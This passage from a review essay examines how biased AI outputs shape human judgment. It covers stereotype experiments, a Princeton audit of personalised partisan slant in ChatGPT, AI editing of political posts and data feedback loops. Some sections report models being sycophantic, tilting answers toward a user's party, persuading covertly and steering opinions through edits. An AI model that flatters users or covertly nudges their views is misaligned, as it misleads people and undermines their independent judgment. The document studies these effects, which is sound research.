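The researchers then had 459 Americans search for and upload pictures of occupations or, in the control group, of unrelated things, and estimate the average age of people in each occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. This figure probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of only 2.39 years.

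Even without pictures, people in the control group thought that workers in occupations they considered female were 2.15 years younger. A better estimate of what searching for pictures added to this gap is 0.84 years, from a regression that accounted for differences between occupations and between participants.

The main result about hiring comes from the control group, who had not looked up any occupations. They recommended hiring older people for occupations they associated with men. This shows that the stereotype can affect hiring, but not that an image search strengthened its effect.

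Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the CVs, it gave older applicants higher scores, especially older men. Among young applicants, it scored women higher than men.

This study comes close to covering the whole path, since it includes online media, language models, a chatbot and people. But it follows two separate routes, one from online images to people and one that ends with a chatbot's output. The participants saw Google's pictures but did not read ChatGPT's CVs. The researchers leave open what originally caused the bias.

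### After the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented disease to test whether a biased AI still affects people's decisions after it stops advising them. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and decided whether each was diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. Some also saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI. These were correct for 50 of the 60 samples but wrong for all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

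People who worked alone rarely got these samples wrong. In the second experiment, the AI stopped giving recommendations after the first phase. In the third, one group had the AI only in the first phase and the other only in the second. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
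| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People continued to make the AI's mistakes after it stopped advising them. The group that practised alone first got 93% of these samples right without help, but made as many mistakes as anyone else once the AI began to advise them. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, but this was not enough to protect them from its influence.

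Vicente and Matute consider whether people learned a wrong rule from the AI or stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. Results for five new samples, each with equal numbers of dark and light cells, favour the first explanation. These samples had no right answer, so an inattentive person should have classified about half of them each way. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among people who had not used it yet.

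The AI in these experiments was a set of labels that the researchers had prepared, so the results don't depend on training data. Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but the second phase followed directly after the first, so they measured the effect only within a single session. Glickman and Sharot also say that further research has to establish how long their effects last.

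Guilbeault and colleagues provide a partial exception. They used an Implicit Association Test to measure how strongly participants associated men with science and women with the arts. Participants took it right after the search task and again three days later. At the later test, only the group that had searched for pictures still had a significantly stronger bias than the control group. The researchers call their results on implicit bias suggestive because the scores varied more between their studies than participants' direct ratings did.

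Warnings seem to help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task and told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but the first did more to stop people from following wrong recommendations and from repeating the errors later. A general warning about errors and bias also worked. Even so, people who were warned and used the AI made more mistakes than people who worked alone. Warnings showed no benefit in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because it is easier to check the colour of cells than the balance of an argument.

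### Turning a stereotype round

If people learn from whatever an AI shows them, an output that contradicts a stereotype should weaken it. The balanced search pages had this effect. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea more directly in four experiments with 782 people.

Participants looked at photographs of young white adults and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impression of each person. An earlier group had rated how strongly people associate each of the 48 traits with men or women. The researchers could therefore measure a participant's bias as

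bias = average rating of traits chosen for men − average rating of traits chosen for women,

where a higher rating means a more typically male trait. Everyone first judged 24 faces alone, and every group started with a bias in the usual direction. They then judged 24 new faces with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI.

When the AI recommended typically male traits for men and typically female ones for women, the participants' bias grew. When it did the opposite, their bias reversed, and they chose more typically male traits for women than for men. The same happened in the third and fourth experiments, where the advice was short descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written from the chosen traits.

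Allan and colleagues conclude that advice that confirms a stereotype is more persuasive than advice that challenges it. In the second experiment, participants' bias reached 46% of the bias in the confirming recommendations, but only 29% of the bias in the challenging ones. This comparison is not quite fair, because people who received challenging advice first had to overcome the bias they started with. Two equally persuasive kinds of advice could produce the same gap. If people's initial bias equalled 8.5% of the bias in the recommendations, and both kinds of advice moved them by 37.5 percentage points, the results would be 8.5 + 37.5 = 46% for confirming advice and −8.5 + 37.5 = 29% for challenging advice, as observed.

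It is harder to explain this way why participants followed recommendations about women equally often whether these confirmed or challenged the stereotype, but were less willing to accept typically female traits in men. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have challenged stereotypes about women but not those about men. GPT-3.5's written descriptions narrowed the gap between how often participants followed confirming and challenging advice, perhaps because a description makes an unexpected trait sound more plausible than a highlighted word does.

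The recommendations stayed on the screen while people made their choices, and nobody tested them afterwards without the AI. The experiments therefore show that people take advice that contradicts a stereotype, but not that they stop believing the stereotype.

They also show that the effect on users depends on the direction of the bias in the output, which can differ from that in the training data. The chat models that van der Linden and colleagues studied made most chefs in their profiles women, although most American chefs are men. If users learn from these profiles as they did from the recommendations, the models could weaken a stereotype common in their training text but leave people with a less accurate idea of who works as a chef.

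## Evidence from ordinary use

In everyday life, people choose which chatbot to use, what to ask it and whether to believe it. A chatbot's slant can affect public opinion only if enough people ask it about politics.

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter used them daily, but only 13% used them for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that by August, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Just 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news.

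Estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information vary widely. Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults said in October that they were doing so. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites another survey that put election-related use at 40% and attributes the difference to how the surveys asked about it. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked about politics more broadly, and 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about it. Someone who once asked a chatbot how tariffs work might count as a user in Verasight's poll but not in Pew's. Verasight also found that 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

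Many people also read AI summaries in search results without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Counting only chatbot users therefore understates how many people AI-written political information could reach.

### The Princeton audit

Most audits use a fresh session, which leaves out anything the chatbot has stored about its user. CITP instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions were about Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from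 OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory was on.

To allow for random variation between answers, CITP measured

effect of memory = average difference between answers with and without memory − average difference between two answers without memory.

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. CITP describes this as more partisan slant, but the measure counts the size of a shift and ignores its direction. If memory moved an answer from +1 to 0, that shift would add to the total even though the answer became more balanced.

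A second result was that, with memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. If the shift was equally large for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers about 0.17 points further apart, on a scale that spans six points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found much larger gaps when they told models a user's politics outright.

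The slant was also subtle. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and CITP concludes that the differences came mainly from what the answers emphasised. A chatbot can be more direct when a user explains what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for progressive sources and strategic voting options because she wanted to stop a Republican from becoming mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman.

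CITP calls its results preliminary. The participants were willing to install the extension, so they may not be typical users, and the researchers chose the questions. Switching memory off doesn't remove all personal information, because a model often still receives the user's name and approximate location. The audit could therefore underestimate the effect of personalisation. Above all, the audit measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

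### When users receive different slants

Personalisation means that a chatbot has no single slant that reaches everyone. In a simple model, the slant that a user receives is

slant = *c* + *p* × *g*,

where *c* is the slant common to all users, *p* is the strength of personalisation, and *g* is −1 for a Democrat and +1 for a Republican. If there are equally many of each, *p* cancels out of the average. Personalised answers could then push the parties apart without moving average opinion at all. An audit from a fresh account mainly measures *c* and can miss *p*.

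A model takes its cues for the personal part from the user's own conversations, but training still matters because it can make the model sycophantic. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) presented five older models with opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change. On average, the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Someone who absorbs this kind of slant becomes surer of an opinion they already hold rather than adopting the model's.

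### Why an effect on public opinion is hard to detect

There is much less evidence on how attitudes change over weeks or months of use. Even the covertly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income had little effect. A default slant would probably affect users' attitudes on a single issue even less, though it could affect their attitudes on many issues at once.

Small effects become smaller still when most people don't use chatbots for politics. Suppose that the 8% of adults in Van Green's survey all moved by a Cohen's d of 0.14, the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries. The population's average would move by

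0.08 × 0.14 ≈ 0.011 standard deviations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting this change between two separate surveys, researchers would need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.0112)² = 125,000

people in each, where 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance. Pew's October survey had 5,273. With the eight-week experiment's effect of 0.034 instead of 0.14, the requirement rises to about two million.

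Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people choose whether to use a chatbot and which one. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. The two age groups may differ politically for reasons unrelated to AI. People may also pick a chatbot because its answers fit the politics they already have.

There is also no clean comparison group. Only about half of adults used any chatbot, but 44% used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, so roughly one adult in five must have used both. Many people who use neither still see AI summaries in search results. If all these models lean the same way, as IssueBench results suggest, comparing one model's users with another's will show little difference even if both groups' attitudes have shifted.

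People also get political information elsewhere. In a May 2026 survey reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, while 68% expected to learn about candidates from news articles. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, also reports that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time.

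Influence can also spread from users to non-users. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026), a French essay on chatbots and voting, notes that media sociologists since the 1950s have found that the media influence people mostly indirectly. Some people follow the media closely and discuss what they learn with friends and family, who influence each other more than the media do. If chatbots work this way, the views of users' friends will shift too, and comparing users with these friends will understate the chatbots' effect.

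### Designs that could detect it

One solution is to encourage a random half of a large group to use a particular chatbot for political questions, for example by giving them a free subscription, and to survey everyone for several months. Not everyone will take up the offer, so researchers divide the difference in attitudes by the difference in use:

effect of use = difference in average attitude / difference in share of users.

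If the offer raises use from 30% to 50% and the groups' average attitudes differ by 0.02 standard deviations, the estimated effect is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 standard deviations among those who used the chatbot because of the offer. This assumes that the offer affects attitudes only through use. The estimate also measures the effect of the chatbot as a whole, including any useful information it provides. To isolate the effect of the slant, researchers would have to encourage one group to use a left-leaning model and the other an otherwise similar right-leaning one.

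Companies could run a more precise test by randomly giving some users a version with a different slant, though this would require consent and independent oversight. If users influence their friends, researchers could randomly assign versions to whole towns or social circles instead of individuals.

When a new model reaches some places before others, its release can also serve as a natural experiment. Researchers would compare how attitudes change in places that have the model with how they change over the same period in places that don't. This works only if attitudes in both groups would have moved in parallel without the new model, which is hard to guarantee during an election campaign.

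CITP's browser extension could also provide a missing record of the answers people receive. Along with repeated surveys of the same people, this record could show whether those who received more slanted answers later shifted in the direction of the slant. Repeated surveys also make small changes easier to detect. But people influence the answers they get, so researchers would still need some random variation in the slant to tell whether it caused the shift. Measuring the slant is also unfinished work. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team tracking chatbots considers it too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

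### How AI editing changes political posts

Chatbots can also reach non-users through text that users publish. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Potsdam and Oxford had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the original text's voice and meaning. Five classifiers per topic then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the new version's. In the main analysis, they left out new versions that switched sides, since a user would be unlikely to publish them.

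Even so, the edits changed the strength of the opinions. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts from Twitter, it made them more favourable towards every topic except atheism. Other models generally showed similar patterns. The topics included feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shift was not simply left-wing. Part of the shift may come from models making posts sound more positive, though this wouldn't explain the result for atheism.

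The edits correlated only moderately with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly (*r* = 0.41). The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts about it in the opposite direction. A model's questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to how it will edit someone else's text. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that models from different companies behave alike because they learned from overlapping internet data, but they did not test this.

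They then calculated what such edits could do to a social network. In their model, each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they see in other people's posts. The weight on the original opinion is λ, which represents stubbornness. The AI pulls every post a fraction *a* of the way towards its own neutral point ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and the total influence that each person exerts is also equal, then

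long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)*a*) × *a*(ν − original average).

The last part, *a*(ν − original average), is the shift from editing everyone's posts once. Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.80 and *a* is 0.1. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.04. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion eventually moves by about 0.076, because people respond to edited posts and then write new ones, which the AI edits again. If λ is 0.6, people hold on to their original views more firmly and the average opinion moves by only 0.025.

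Simulations tested the effect on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with simulated opinions. When 60% of users used the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The simulated users always published the edited version and gave it the same weight as any other post, so the results show how a small bias could grow but are not evidence that it has.

Platforms can create such a bias without changing the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to a post. They used 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok's context supported the post's position significantly more often when the post opposed abortion rights. This slant was no longer significant when the researchers removed one guideline, which told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge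 mainstream narratives. Training data can't explain this difference, because the model was the same with and without the guideline.

### When AI text becomes training data

Developers may collect AI-edited text from the web to train later models, and its style may already be more uniform than that of human writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues found that when language models polished texts, the variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50% but the core content remained. A uniform style therefore doesn't necessarily mean uniform opinions.

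When models learn from earlier models' outputs, whether a bias grows depends on how the models produce those outputs and how much new human data arrives. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the photographs are labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will label every new woman a nurse, while one that copies the proportions will use that label two-thirds of the time.

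Suppose the dataset starts with 300 photographs. Each round adds 30 that people labelled in the original proportions and 120 that the latest model labelled. The share of nurses in the training data then changes as follows.

| Round | Model picks the likelier label | Model copies the proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 66.7% |
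| Long run | 93.3% | 66.7% |

Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit. Suppose that each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, and that a model's bias never exceeds the bias of its training data by more than δ. However many rounds follow, the total amplification is at most

(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ.

Once the process has settled, if the data have an added bias *B*, the model has at most *B* + δ. The human examples add no bias, so *B* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*B* + δ). Solving this gives *B* = *k*δ/*m*, and adding δ gives the limit on the model's added bias. If δ is one percentage point and models produce 80% of the new examples, the bias can never grow by more than five points. If models produce half of them, the limit is two points.

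Their experiments mostly fitted this account. One image classifier kept close to the proportions in its data, and the share of pictures labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels. Bias grew much faster in a program that named activities and the people doing them. Women made up about 70% of the people in the images selected for the test, but the first model predicted a woman in 90% of the images, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds.

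In a language experiment, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to complete sentences from the web. The model generated 80% of the new examples. They compared drawing words at random from the more probable options with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the estimated limit. The share of toxic text did not rise with either method, so a feedback loop doesn't make every undesirable trait worse.

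In their later experiment, Proskurina and colleagues replaced all the earlier training text in each round, so *m* in the formula is zero and there is no limit on amplification. Commercial developers can keep older human text and filter what they add, so their situation is closer to Taori and Hashimoto's, but they can't always tell which new text a model wrote.

The limit also assumes that people keep producing the same kind of data. That may not hold if they learn a model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. If the people labelling the healthcare photographs began to say "nurse" 80% of the time, even a model that copied its data perfectly would drift from 67% towards 80%.
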